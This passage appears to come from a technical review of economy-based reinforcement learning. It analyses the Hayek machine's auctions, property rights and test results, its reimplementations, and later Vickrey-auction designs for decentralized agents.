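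Hayek3 removes an agent when its wealth drops below its starting capital, and returns what is left to the agent's creator. If a new agent with 200 bids 30, wins and earns nothing, it is removed and its creator gets back 170, a loss of 30. An idle agent with a wealth of 3,000 can still produce copies, as idle rules could in Holland's systems, but the copies' losses reduce its wealth, and it stops producing them once its wealth is down to 2,000.

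Agents also pay a tax on computing, usually one millionth of a unit of money for each instruction they run. The rate is tiny because every agent runs its program in every auction, and losing bidders pay the tax too. If 1,000 agents each ran 100 instructions in each of 50 auctions, the total tax on one problem would be 5. Taken literally, the published pseudocode removes a newcomer after its first problem unless it has made a profit, because even a small tax takes it below its starting capital.

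Some of these rules restrict the freedom the market is supposed to provide. An agent can't decide how much to invest in a copy, or negotiate the profit share with it. Baum and Durdanovic tried to set values an owner might reasonably have chosen, but they concede that doing so by decree resembles price fixing. In an earlier version, creators could write the profit share into the code of their offspring.

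### The agents' profits add up to the reward minus the first bid

Suppose a problem takes T auctions. Let b(t) be the winning bid in auction t and r(t) the reward that follows the winner's actions. The winner's profit, before tax and the creator's share, is

profit(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) − b(t)

After the last auction nobody buys the world, so b(T+1) is zero. Adding up the profits cancels every bid except the first, since each of the others is one agent's cost and another's income:

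total profit = total reward − b(1)

For example, Hayek3 solved a puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a marked car out. The solution took five auctions and earned a reward of 13. Baum and Durdanovic give the bids, from which the profits can be calculated.

| Auction | Winner | Bid paid | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
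| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 | −0.853 |
| Total | | | | 6.251 |

The total is the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.749. Agent A1198 won the last two auctions, so it bought the world from itself at the end. It paid 13.741 to A1006 for a world that brought in 13, so it lost 0.741. It survived because it made money on other puzzles.

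Bids after the first affect only how the agents divide the total. If A1198 had won the fourth auction with a bid of 10, it would have made a profit of 3, and A1006 would have earned 3.741 less. If competition pushes the first bid up to the full expected reward, the agents as a group break even on average.

By this arithmetic, D, the idle rule that shared C's reward in Holland's scheme, cannot profit as long as other agents bid accurately. D can't collect anything while C owns the world. If D buys the world just before C does, at the full price of 100, and leaves it unchanged, C will pay no more than 100 for it. D breaks even before tax and loses slightly after it.

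### Why a newcomer should have to raise the reward

Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable transactions, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system. For example, suppose an established chain of agents earns a reward of R at the end, and competition has raised every bid in the chain to R. A newcomer then buys the world somewhere along the chain, and its actions change the final reward to R′.

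To win the auction, the newcomer must outbid the agent that would otherwise have won, so it pays at least R. Later agents won't pay more than R′ for the world it leaves behind, because they would lose money. The newcomer's profit therefore can't exceed R′ − R, which is positive only if the newcomer has raised the reward.

The harmful rule that gained 40 in a shared system loses 16 here. It again turns a reward of 100 into 80, but now it has to buy the world from an owner that bids 95, so it pays 96 and collects 80. The owner receives 96 instead of the 100 it would have earned, so it loses 4. Together they lose 20, which is also the system's loss.

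The owner's bid determines whether this protection works. In the table, the newcomer always bids 1 more than the owner.

| Owner's bid | Newcomer's profit | Owner's gain from the sale, compared with acting itself | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | −39 | −20 |
| 79 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 95 | −16 | −4 | −20 |
| 100 | −21 | 1 | −20 |

If an owner bids only 60, the harmful newcomer can buy the world and make a profit. Baum's argument excludes this case because a rational owner would not sell the world for 61 when keeping it would earn 100. But the owner in the table may have paid only 50, in which case the sale adds 11 to its account and nothing shows that selling was a mistake. The harmful agent keeps profiting until a competitor that takes the better action bids more than 80.

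Baum and Durdanovic also claim the converse, that an agent can enter if it improves the system. But the newcomer can profit only if some buyer bids more for the better state it produces. Suppose its work raises the final reward from 100 to 120, but the next agent still bids 100. The next agent gets the extra 20, while the newcomer, which paid slightly more than 100 to win its auction, makes a small loss and disappears.

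Baum's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998) gave a formal result. A 2007 post of the same title by a discussion group, the Emergent Epistemology Salon, reproduces part of the abstract. In the abstract, Baum compares his result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics, according to which trade in an ideal competitive market ends in a state where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Baum's result gives conditions under which rational agents, including ones with limited computing power, will collaborate on earning reward. He conjectured that simulated economies could reach such collaboration starting from agents that have little knowledge and are not rational, and he cited two working systems as support.

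Hayek3 differs considerably from the theorem because its first agents are random code. Baum and Durdanovic expect competition to close this gap. In their account, irrational agents lose money to the others until they go broke, leaving agents that work with others to extract money from the world.

### Parasites that live on bad bids

That process takes time, and a parasite can profit in the meantime. Suppose agent P buys the world for 50, changes nothing and sells it for 60 to agent V, which then earns a reward of 50. P gains 10 on every problem and V loses 10. If V started with 200 and now has 700, it can support P for 50 problems before the next loss takes it below its starting capital.

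V's replacement may also overbid. A new agent disappears after the first problem on which it loses money, but it starts with 200 in capital and could in principle spend all of it on a worthless state, and the agent that sold it the world would keep the money. As in PSALMs, a creator pays for its offspring's mistakes, so a family of overbidders eventually runs out of money. If new agents brought in money from outside, there would always be more victims.

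A buyer won't go broke if its gains offset its losses. Westerdale's overgeneral rule b, which paid the useless rule h as readily as the useful rule d, can be in this position. Suppose h and d open equally often, and b always buys from them for 5. After d, b sells to e for 10 and gains 5. After h, b finds no buyer and loses 5. On average b breaks even, so it can keep paying h.

Competition can correct this only if the right competitor appears. An agent that does b's work only after d can bid 6 there and make a profit of 4. That leaves b with the losing half of its business, and it soon goes broke. With no buyer left, h also fails, and the average reward rises from 5 to 10. The competitor has to distinguish the two situations, as XCS's accurate rules did. Ownership and conserved money make such an agent profitable, but the search through random programs still has to find it.

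An owner that outbids everyone pays itself, so one that greatly overvalues the world can keep it at almost no cost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), who restate Hayek's cycle in modern terms in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, suggest preventing such holdouts by charging the owner a small fraction of its wealth as rent at each step. A rent of 1 per cent would halve the owner's wealth in 69 steps. Hayek3 has no rent, but its problems end after a limited number of moves. A holdout that paid 60 for the world loses that 60 if the moves run out before it earns a reward. In a world that never restarted, the holdout would lose the purchase price only once and could block every other agent from then on.

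### Why bids have to rise along a chain

The profit formula also restricts which programs can survive in such an economy. If no reward arrives until the end, an agent's only income is the next agent's bid. It can avoid losses only if, on average, the next bid is at least as high as its own, or slightly higher once taxes and payments to creators are included.

Bids don't have to rise on every occasion. If an agent's actions lead half the time to a state worth 100 and half the time to a dead end, it can bid up to 50, and the next bid will be either 100 or nothing. Bids rise towards the reward on problems the system solves, as they did in Rush Hour, and stay low or fall on problems it fails. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, once the market settles, agents do best by bidding the value function, which is the total future reward expected from a state.

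A human programmer would often use bids differently, to give some rules priority over others. Suppose a robot has a rule "drive towards the lever" with a fixed bid of 50. The programmer adds a rule "if there is an obstacle ahead, steer around it" and gives it a bid of 90, so that it takes precedence when both apply. Once the robot is clear of the obstacle, the driving rule buys the world from the steering rule for 50. The steering rule paid 90, so it loses 40 at every obstacle until it goes broke and the robot starts hitting obstacles.

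No fixed bid works for the steering rule, because it has to bid more than 50 to win and no more than 50 to avoid a loss. The driving rule is a default and the steering rule is its exception, which is the arrangement Holland hoped for. This arrangement can survive if the driving rule's condition excludes obstacles, or if the driving rule bids less when an obstacle is in the way, but either change makes the default rule handle the exception itself.

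Loops cause a similar difficulty. When two agents with fixed bids take turns, each receives what the other bids. If the bids differ, the higher bidder loses money, so bids can't give one agent priority over the other. Kwee and colleagues give an example from their version of Hayek4, the fourth machine, in which each agent has a fixed bid. The agents had to copy a stack of four blocks for a reward of 100. The first bid was 7.78 and the last was 35.80. In between, an agent that dug blocks out of one stack alternated with an agent that put them on another, and both bid 8.07.

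A reward inside the loop loosens this restriction. If each round of the loop brings a reward of 10, one agent can bid up to 10 more than the other without either making a loss. Hayek1, the 1996 version, used simple rules much like Holland's. It could not solve large block problems without extra rewards for partial progress, which Baum and Durdanovic blame on the rising-bid condition.

Lettau and Uhlig, the economists who described good-state bias, independently pointed out that many programs a person could write in such a language would be unstable. This also weakens Stephanie Forrest's 1985 result that the rule language of classifier systems is universal, meaning that it can express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic note that nobody knows whether the language is still universal when limited to programs in which every rule earns at least as much as it pays.

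Hayek3's agents avoid much of the difficulty because they calculate a new bid for each state. In the block problems, an agent that clears away misplaced blocks has to act before the agents that build the stack. If bids were fixed, it would have to outbid the builders to go first, and would then lose money when they bought the world for less. In Hayek3 every agent bids little while few blocks are in the right place, so the clearing agent can win with a low bid. As correct blocks accumulate, the builders' bids rise, and the clearing agent can sell for more than it paid.

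## Tests of the Hayek machine, 1996 to 2001

If Baum's argument is right, an economy with single ownership and conserved money should grow long chains of useful agents, and an economy that breaks either rule should fail. Baum and Durdanovic tested both predictions. They published learning curves and tables for the economy that kept the rules, but only briefly described what happened when they broke the rules.

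### Copying a stack of blocks

Most of the tests used Blocks World, a standard puzzle in AI research in which a program moves blocks between stacks. Baum and Durdanovic's version has four stacks. One is a template of n coloured blocks, which the program can't touch. The other three together hold n blocks of the same colours, randomly stacked. The program can lift the top block from any of these three and put it on another. It has to build a copy of the template on one particular stack and then signal that it is done.

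A correct copy earns a reward of n if it is finished within a move limit, set at two and a half times the number of moves the best human-written algorithm needs. Anything else earns nothing, so an economy that places 99 of 100 blocks correctly earns no more than one that does nothing. With so few stacks, the next block needed is often under several others, which must be moved first.

Hayek3 had to train on easy problems before hard ones, because an agent made of random code can sometimes solve a one-block problem just by declaring that it is done, but has practically no chance with 50 blocks. Until some agent earned a reward, every problem had a single block. After that, the training program raised the level by one when the economy was solving more than 75 per cent of problems at the current level and more than 30 per cent at the next. At level 50, the program drew problem sizes at random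 between 1 and 62.

In the most successful runs, agents could also use a ready-made function called NumCorrect, which counts the correct blocks in the copy from the bottom up to the first mistake. With this function and three colours, Hayek3 learned to solve practically all 100-block problems after a few hundred thousand training problems. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of 200-block problems. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz PC, but the trained economy solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds. Hundreds of agents acted one after another, each making tens of moves.

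The published scores leave out problems on which a new agent appeared. New agents often caused failures, so the average reward during training was lower than these scores. Baum and Durdanovic point out that anyone can get the higher performance by suspending the creation of agents. Excluding those problems is a fair way to measure what the economy has learned, but new agents kept disrupting even a successful Hayek3, much as they disrupted Holland's chains.

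### Cleaners, stackers and closers

A trained economy contained 1,000 agents or more. Their bidding programs looked complicated, but nearly all of them amounted to

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

where NumCorrect is the count after the agent's own moves, and A and B are roughly constant for each agent. Baum and Durdanovic found three types. Cleaners took blocks off the copy and had a positive B. Stackers, by far the largest group, added blocks to the copy and had a B that was small or negative. Closers declared the problem done, and their B was slightly higher than that of the stackers.

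In an example with invented numbers, the template has ten blocks and every agent has an A of 0.9. B is 0.3 for cleaners, 0.1 for closers and 0 for stackers. The copy starts with one correct block and two wrong ones on top of it. A stacker can only add to the wrong blocks, so it bids 0.9. A closer bids 1.0. A cleaner that removes the wrong blocks bids 1.2 and wins.

| Auction | Winner | Correct blocks afterwards | Bid paid | Income | Profit |
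|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaner | 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Stacker | 4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Stacker | 7 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Stacker | 10 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Closer | 10 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

One more correct block raises a bid by 0.9, so B decides an auction only when no agent can add a correct block, either because wrong blocks are in the way or because the copy is complete. Hundreds of stackers each try a different sequence of moves on their own copy of the world, and the one that makes the most progress wins the auction. The method fails when the next block lies under five or ten others and no stacker can uncover it, which happens more often with more colours. Runs with 10 or 20 colours needed up to 3,000 agents and reliably solved problems of up to 50 blocks.

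These chains are much longer than the few rules that classifier systems usually managed, but they are also easier to learn than a chain of the same length in Holland's system, where credit had to travel back one rule at a time. A Hayek3 stacker calculates its bid from a formula. If it learned on five-block problems that each correct block is worth about 0.9, it can make a sensible bid when 150 blocks are already in place. The same stackers can also act repeatedly on one problem. The bid formula therefore contributed a lot to the long chains, and NumCorrect was its most important part.

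### Runs without NumCorrect

Baum and Durdanovic also ran Hayek3 without NumCorrect. The agents could still look up the colour at any position, and they evolved a loop that compared the copy with the template from the bottom up. The loop did not check that the positions it compared held blocks, but the economy still solved problems of about 50 blocks.

Evolving the exact function required a mutation that added the missing check in one step. Baum and Durdanovic made this easier with an instruction that runs one of two pieces of code, chosen with equal probability. An agent could then contain both the old expression and a new one, and its profit would fall between what the two would earn separately. A later mutation could make either choice permanent. With this instruction, Hayek3 consistently found the exact function.

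Performance nevertheless fell. Each count now took hundreds of slow instructions, so runs were perhaps 100 times slower, and after a week the economy reliably solved only 20-block problems. Baum and Durdanovic thought a faster computer would restore performance, since the learning curve had the same shape as before. Their results without NumCorrect are better evidence for the economy than the 200-block record, because the agents had to learn how to recognise progress.

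### Other learning methods

Other methods did much worse on the same task, even though Baum and Durdanovic made it easier for some of them by detecting a finished copy automatically. These methods included temporal-difference learning, with a neural network estimating the value of each position; genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by their total reward; and hill climbing, which repeatedly changes one program and keeps the improvements.

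| Method | Help with the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Finished copies detected | 4 blocks |
| Neural network | Finished copies detected, NumCorrect supplied | About 8 blocks, then unstable |
| Genetic programming | None | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block problems |
| Genetic programming | Finished copies detected | 80% of 4-block and 30% of 5-block problems |
| Hill climbing | Not stated | About 4 blocks |

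The neural network's result shows that NumCorrect alone doesn't solve the problem. But the network was at a disadvantage, because it received only the top five blocks of each stack as input and had to evaluate progress after every move. A Hayek3 agent could look at any block and make tens of moves before any agent valued the result. Genetic programming is the closest comparison, since it used the same programming language as Hayek3. Baum and Durdanovic tried it with populations of up to 1,000, but it had to fit the entire solution into one program. The gap between genetic programming and Hayek3 therefore shows the benefit of dividing the work among many programs, but it doesn't show that ownership and conserved money are the only way to divide it.

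Planning programs, which search for a solution to one given problem, could handle larger stacks. Baum and Durdanovic cite a 1998 planner by Jana Koehler that took 5 minutes to solve an 80-block problem and 11 minutes for 100 blocks. Her problems were simpler, because every block started directly on the table. The planner was also given the goal, whereas Hayek3 had to learn it from rewards.

### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

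Hayek3 made progress on Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic tried several rewards and ways of describing the cube. When they rewarded only a full solution and supplied a count of correctly coloured faces, the economy learned to solve 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30.

Other runs started with thoroughly scrambled cubes and rewarded partial progress. In one version, the reward depended on how many of the small cubes were correctly placed, counting in a fixed order. Hayek3 learned to place about ten of the 20 that can move relative to the centres. Every version levelled off after a few days. Further progress needed longer sequences of moves that left the finished part intact, and random changes to the code were very unlikely to produce them.

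Rush Hour, the sliding-car puzzle, comes with 40 numbered problems. The training program started Hayek3 on versions with most of the cars removed, then put cars back as Hayek3 improved. The reward rose steeply with the share of cars present, so an agent couldn't get rich on the easy versions alone. A puzzle that paid 13 with all its cars paid about 1.3 with half of them and 0.13 with almost none.

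A typical run learned to solve about five full puzzles at a time, and the best run solved nine. Across all runs, Hayek3 solved 15 of the 40, usually with two to five agents per solution. A random search had needed about 70,800 moves to solve one of these, number 8, while Hayek3 had a limit of about 800. Genetic programming with the same instructions never solved a full puzzle, even when Baum and Durdanovic trained it on only the first one.

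Bids rose on solved Rush Hour puzzles, and similarly, the first and last winning bids in Blocks World moved apart as the economy became effective. These measurements support Baum's claim that prices come to estimate future reward, but they don't show what would have happened under different economic rules.

### Runs that broke the rules

To test property rights, Baum and Durdanovic replaced the highest-bid auction with a bid-weighted lottery like the one in ZCS and kept everything else the same. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

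They give a measured result only for this rule-breaking experiment, and they don't say how many runs it covers. The difference between six blocks and 200 is too large to be ordinary variation. It is less clear that the loss of property rights caused it, because a lottery also makes the economy choose worse actions.

Suppose one agent can raise the number of correct blocks to ten, while 999 others would leave it at nine, and each bids the number it would reach. The best agent would always win an auction, but in a lottery weighted by bids its chance is only 10 in 9,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The economy would therefore act almost at random even if every agent owned its property securely and bid with perfect accuracy. The lottery in ZCS does less harm because ZCS chooses among only a few possible moves.

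A cleaner test would keep the highest-bid auction but bar the current owner from bidding. Owners could then no longer refuse to sell, and chance would play no larger part than before. Baum and Durdanovic also didn't report a run in which several agents were active at once and shared the reward, although they blamed this arrangement for the tragedy of the commons in Holland's systems.

The evidence for conservation of money is a description without figures. If new agents started with money from outside the economy, the system immediately learned to exploit it and agents stopped cooperating to solve problems. Programming errors that created money had the same effect more than once. These errors are useful evidence in one respect, because nobody designed them to confirm the theory.

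This result is plausible because outside money guarantees a steady supply of newcomers that overbid. If one of them overpays by 50 for a worthless state, the seller gains more than the most an agent could earn from a 40-block problem, so selling to newcomers becomes more profitable than stacking blocks.

Money can also leave an economy too quickly. Baum and Durdanovic found no clear difference between computing taxes of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ per instruction, although runs at the lowest rate seemed slower. At rates above about 10⁻⁵, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, a tax of 10⁻⁴ would take 500 per problem instead of 5. The reward for a 100-block problem is 100, so the agents could not all stay solvent, however the money was divided.

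### The other versions of Hayek

Hayek's economic rules stayed much the same between 1996 and 2000, but the language of its agents changed several times, and the results changed with it. Baum's Hayek1, which used simple rules, learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size, but only with extra rewards for partial progress. Those rewards remove most of the credit assignment problem, because agents that make useful early moves no longer have to wait for later agents to pay them.

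Hayek2's agents were programs in a low-level machine language modelled on Tierra. In *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies*, Baum and Durdanovic (1998) reported that Hayek2 evolved code for Blocks World and outperformed their hill-climbing and genetic programs, which had matched a simple search program with hand-coded knowledge. Two years later they called Hayek2's language ineffective and impossible for people to understand.

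Baum and Durdanovic (2000) presented Hayek4, the successor to Hayek3, in *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems* at a workshop on classifier systems in Paris. A Post production system is a set of rules that match a pattern in a string of symbols and rewrite the string. Such a system can express any computation, and they doubted that Hayek3's language could. They said that Hayek4 learned a program that could solve Blocks World problems of any size. But it made little progress on Rubik's cube, again because the search for longer code was too hard.

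These differences make it hard to credit the economic rules alone for the successes, which also required a suitable language and training problems that started out easy. The failures aren't evidence against ownership or conserved money, since the economy can only select among agents that mutation has produced.

### Agents that create agents

Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version of Hayek3 in which some agents specialised in writing others. These creators never bid for the world. They can write a new agent from scratch, or pick an existing one at random, search its code for a certain pattern and replace that pattern.

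Creators depended for income on a share of their offspring's profits. If a creator modified an existing agent, it split this income equally with whoever held the rights to the original code. A creator's income came from money its offspring had earned, unlike the credit that Eurisko's H59 claimed. Bad creators ran out of money and disappeared along with their families.

Baum and Durdanovic tested whether creators had learned anything by running a control in which the system replaced each agent the creators wrote with a mutated one. After a week, the economy with working creators performed 30 to 50 per cent better than the control. Some creators had evolved ways to produce useful stackers or cleaners by changing sequences of moves. But matching patterns took so much computing time that the economy with creators did no better than the simple one without them.

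The control was well designed because both economies had the overhead of running creators. The comparison shows that an economy can reward agents for improving other agents. In these experiments, the benefit of the improvement was about equal to the overhead of producing it.

### An independent reimplementation

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 in 2001 at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland. They described it as difficult to reproduce and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". Several settings needed tuning. Baum and Durdanovic had called Hayek largely robust to changes in its settings, although they had done little tuning and saw considerable variation between runs.

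The Swiss team first built an economy from five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution to Blocks World. Each agent had one rule, one action and one bid. The rule with the lowest bid applied in every position and moved a block off the copy. Other rules applied only when the copy was correct so far, and dug out the next block or put it in place. The agents reliably built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 training problems and 30 blocks within 1,000.

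This arrangement resembles the defaults and exceptions that Holland hoped for. The default can survive here because it acts first and sells to agents that bid more. In the four-block problem with the repeated bids of 8.07, the agent that dug out blocks acted four times and made no profit, because it always sold the world for what it had paid. Nearly all the profit went to the agent that placed the second-to-last block, which gained 27.73, and the agent that finished the stack, which gained 64.20. The solution depended on the digging agent, but any tax would have left that agent with a loss on this problem.

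When Kwee and colleagues let the economy create unmutated copies of these agents, progress became much slower. They suspected that the copies disrupted the solution, because the bidding scheme let newcomers win every auction. When the economy had to find a solution by itself, it typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stalled.

This failure doesn't refute the claims for Hayek4, because the new version differed from the original in several ways. Each agent had only one rule, whereas the original allowed several. An additional learning method adjusted the agents' bids. Every solved problem earned a reward of 100 regardless of its size, so a one-block stack earned as much as a 20-block stack for far less work, which may have weakened the incentive to learn harder problems. Still, the universal solver was the strongest result for Hayek4, and the one independent attempt to reproduce it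 failed.

### A memory of one bit

Kwee and colleagues also gave Hayek a memory, which earlier versions lacked. They adapted a small maze that Cliff and Ross had used to test ZCS. The system starts at the left or right end and has to reach food in the middle. Two positions look identical, but the system has to move east from one and west from the other. A one-bit register lets it record which side it came from.

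After about 1,000 problems, the economy had learned to solve the maze from either side. The population had grown to 1,000 or more and then shrunk to eight agents, which all bid 100, the full reward. The system made sure the register held 0 before it reached the ambiguous position on the left, and 1 before it reached the one on the right. One agent then moved east when it read 0, and another moved west when it read 1.

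The solution included a detour. If the system started on the left with the register at 0, one agent changed it to 1, another moved north, and a third changed it back to 0. The first change was necessary only because the agent that moved north required a 1, although moving north was correct with either value. Since every agent paid 100 and received 100, the extra step cost only a small tax. As in Holland's original bucket brigade, the bids did not favor shorter routes.

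The result shows that agents can use memory in an economy with a single owner. A rule that wrote to Holland's message list could collect payment alongside other rules, but an agent that writes to Hayek's register has to buy the world first and find a buyer for it afterwards. The result doesn't put Hayek ahead of ZCS, which had also learned its version of this maze with one bit of memory.

### Economies with fewer rules

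Two later projects kept the auction but relaxed other parts of the design. Schaul's thesis, *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver* (2005), which Baum helped to supervise, applied a Hayek economy to Sokoban, a game in which a worker pushes barrels into storage places. The economy solved easy levels with one or two barrels. When it could use every available instruction, it also solved one traditional level that needs 97 pushes, but it didn't learn to do so efficiently and repeatedly.

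The most successful agents tended to work alone, with a single agent outbidding all the others, keeping control of the level and finishing it without help. Schaul blamed the lack of reward before the end, which made cooperation slow to evolve. Another possible cause is that a central bank gave new agents their starting money, which Baum had warned against. In Schaul's worked example, each agent starts with 1,000, as much as the reward for solving the level. A third possible cause is that Schaul supplied powerful ready-made instructions, such as one that takes a barrel all the way to a given place, so simple levels left little work to share. His results can't separate these explanations.

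In *GP Classifier Problem Decomposition Using First-Price and Second-Price Auctions*, Lichodzijewski and Heywood (2007) called Hayek very difficult to replicate, citing the Swiss experience, and built a much simpler system. Their agents bid for the right to classify examples, such as tumours or flowers, and earned 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Agents paid no taxes and made no payments to their creators. Each new agent started with as much wealth as the poorest survivor had, so the system could create money, but it didn't collapse.

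This is probably because agents in this system don't buy from one another. Winners pay their bids to the environment, so when a newcomer bids too much, no other agent profits from the mistake. Without sales between agents, the system also has no chains, so its success provides little evidence about how to pay agents for early steps.

Lichodzijewski and Heywood compared two auctions on four data sets. In the first-price auction, winners paid their own bids. In the second, a winner with the right answer paid the highest bid from agents that favoured a different answer, and the agent that made that bid had to pay it too. Accuracy was about the same under both. Averaged over 30 runs, both scored lower than an established decision-tree program on three of the four data sets, although their best runs matched or beat it on all four. The auctions differed most clearly in their bids. Agents in the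 first-price auction often bid nearly the full reward even when their answer was wrong, and the second auction reduced those bids.

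## Second-price auctions and economies of language models, 2020 to 2026

In the Hayek machine, the winner of an auction pays what it bid. Baum expected competition to push bids up to the full value of the world, but a winner keeps more if it bids less, so agents have a reason to underbid. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaced this auction with one in which the truthful bid is also the most profitable. Its agents set their bids with small neural networks. By 2026, other researchers were running similar markets among language models.

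### Why the winner pays the second-highest bid

Suppose an agent can buy the world, act on it and sell it for 90, and its only rival bids 70. The agent would break even if it bid 90, but it could win with a bid of 71 and make 19. An agent that learns from its profits will therefore lower its bid towards 70, or towards zero if it has no rival. Holland's rules couldn't do this because a fixed formula set their bids. Low bids also reduce the income of agents earlier in the chain, because each buyer pays its bid to the previous owner.

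In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction that removes the reason to underbid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the winner's own bid has no effect on the price. If the world is worth 90 to an agent and the rival bids 70, the agent earns 20 with any bid above 70 and nothing with a lower one. If the rival bids 95, the agent could win only by bidding more than 95, and would lose 5. Bidding exactly 90 is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, because no other bid would earn the agent more, whatever the rival does.

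### Three ways to pay the seller

When agents resell the world at every step, the system also needs a rule for how much the seller gets. Chang and colleagues compare three schemes. The table shows each for bids of 90 and 70, omitting a small discount on the seller's income.

| Scheme | Buyer pays | Previous owner receives | Money created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Vickrey | 70 | 90 | 20 |
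| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The bucket brigade conserves money but encourages low bids. The Vickrey scheme encourages truthful bids and pays the seller the full value of the state it has produced, but the system has to add 20 to make up the difference. The credit-conserving version encourages truthful bids and conserves money, but it underpays the seller. The difficulty is to combine truthful bidding and conservation of money with full payment to the seller.

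Paying sellers too little can lead the market to choose the wrong action. Suppose one action leads to a state that attracts bids of 90 and 70, and another leads to a state that attracts bids of 80 and 79. Under the credit-conserving scheme, the first state sells for 70 and the second for 79. The market then favours the second action, although the state it leads to is worth 10 less.

Creating money causes a different problem. Under the plain Vickrey scheme, a buyer whose rival bids 70 can bid 1,000 and still pay only 70. The seller receives 1,000, and agents further back raise their bids for the chance to sell at that price. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. An agent that sold the world to itself this way would collect 1,000 and pay 70, and would be very successful in an economy like Baum's. Chang's agents have no accounts and can't go bankrupt. Each just adjusts its bids to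 increase its profit on the current transaction.

To reconcile the three schemes, Chang and colleagues give every agent a clone that can take the same action. An agent and its clone value the world equally, so if they bid truthfully, the two highest bids are both 90. The buyer then pays 90 and the seller receives 90 under every scheme.

### What the equilibrium result proves

Baum had observed informally that an agent should bid the total future reward expected if it acts now and the best agents act afterwards. If every agent does this, the highest bidder is always the agent that should act. Chang and colleagues prove this and show that the Vickrey auction makes such bids a dominant strategy for agents that know these expected rewards.

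In practice the agents don't know them, so they have to learn what the world is worth from the next sale. The winner's profit under the Vickrey scheme is

profit = reward + discount × highest bid in the next auction − second-highest bid in this one

Because the value of the world to one agent now depends on what others will bid later, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. It is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs.

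The result is stronger for tasks with a limited number of steps, where truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. No sale follows the last step, so only the reward matters there and truthful bidding is dominant. Agents at the step before can rely on those bids, and the same reasoning works back to the first step.

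The proof assumes that each agent cares only about its current transaction. It also doesn't show that agents will learn to bid truthfully, and other equilibria exist. Suppose the world is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse agent stays in control.

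Adding clones does not remove the bad equilibrium in theory, because one agent can still bid 100 while all the others, including its clone, bid 0. Chang and colleagues expect clones to prevent this outcome by competing with each other during learning. In their standard implementation, the two clones share one bidding network, so an agent that bids 100 usually faces a similar bid from its clone.

### Tests with and without clones

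The simplest test had one step and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A Vickrey auction with clones produced the bids closest to these rewards and the best choice of actions. The same auction without clones and a first-price auction both did worse.

The next task was a six-position corridor where one kind of agent moved left and the other moved right. The system started at the left end and earned 0.8 if it reached the right end within 20 steps. Without clones, it failed to learn the best route under any of the three schemes. Under the bucket brigade, bids fell almost to zero because agents learned to pay as little as possible. Bids also fell almost to zero under the credit-conserving scheme, where each seller received only the second-highest bid and the value of a position shrank with every step back from the goal.

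With clones, the credit-conserving scheme learned fastest and produced the most accurate bids. The plain Vickrey scheme formed a bubble even with clones, and the agents that moved left outbid those that moved right. This could happen because each clone draws its bid at random from the same distribution, so the two highest bids usually differ a little. Suppose bids for the position two steps from the goal average 0.80, but the highest is usually 0.84. An agent one step from the goal can then earn about 0.83, after the discount, by moving back and selling, but only 0.80 by moving forward.

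The plain and credit-conserving schemes differ only in whether the seller receives the highest or the second-highest bid, so comparing them is closer to a controlled test of conservation than anything Baum and Durdanovic reported. The test covers money created by sales, but not starting money for newcomers.

Another task showed a problem that can arise when a state has only one serious buyer. The system could earn 0.5 per step by alternating between two positions, or 0.3 per step by staying at the second. The agent Left could move from the second position to the first, and Right could move back or stay at the second. At the first position, Left's only move led to endless losses, so it bid zero. Under the credit-conserving scheme without clones, Right could therefore buy the first position for nothing, which left Left unpaid for moving there.

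Left's bid at the second position was then only its immediate reward of 0.5. Right could stay there, earn 0.3 and sell the position to itself for 0.5, so it bid about 0.8 and won every time. The system kept earning 0.3 per step. With clones, the two copies of Right competed for the first position, so Left could sell it at a good price and the system learned a better policy.

Chang and colleagues also tried agents with more complicated actions. In a simulated building with two rooms, three agents had ready-made routines for opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue square. When the reward moved from the green square to the blue one, the market adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same routines. Fewer of the market's network weights changed, and by smaller amounts. They suggest that the market adapted faster because its agents learned from local payments,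 but describe this evidence as incomplete.

In a final task, agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until a separate program could recognise them, with an average score of 0.933 out of 1. None of these experiments bred new agents or let agents go bankrupt, so they don't show whether a parasite could enter such a market.

### Contracts between language models

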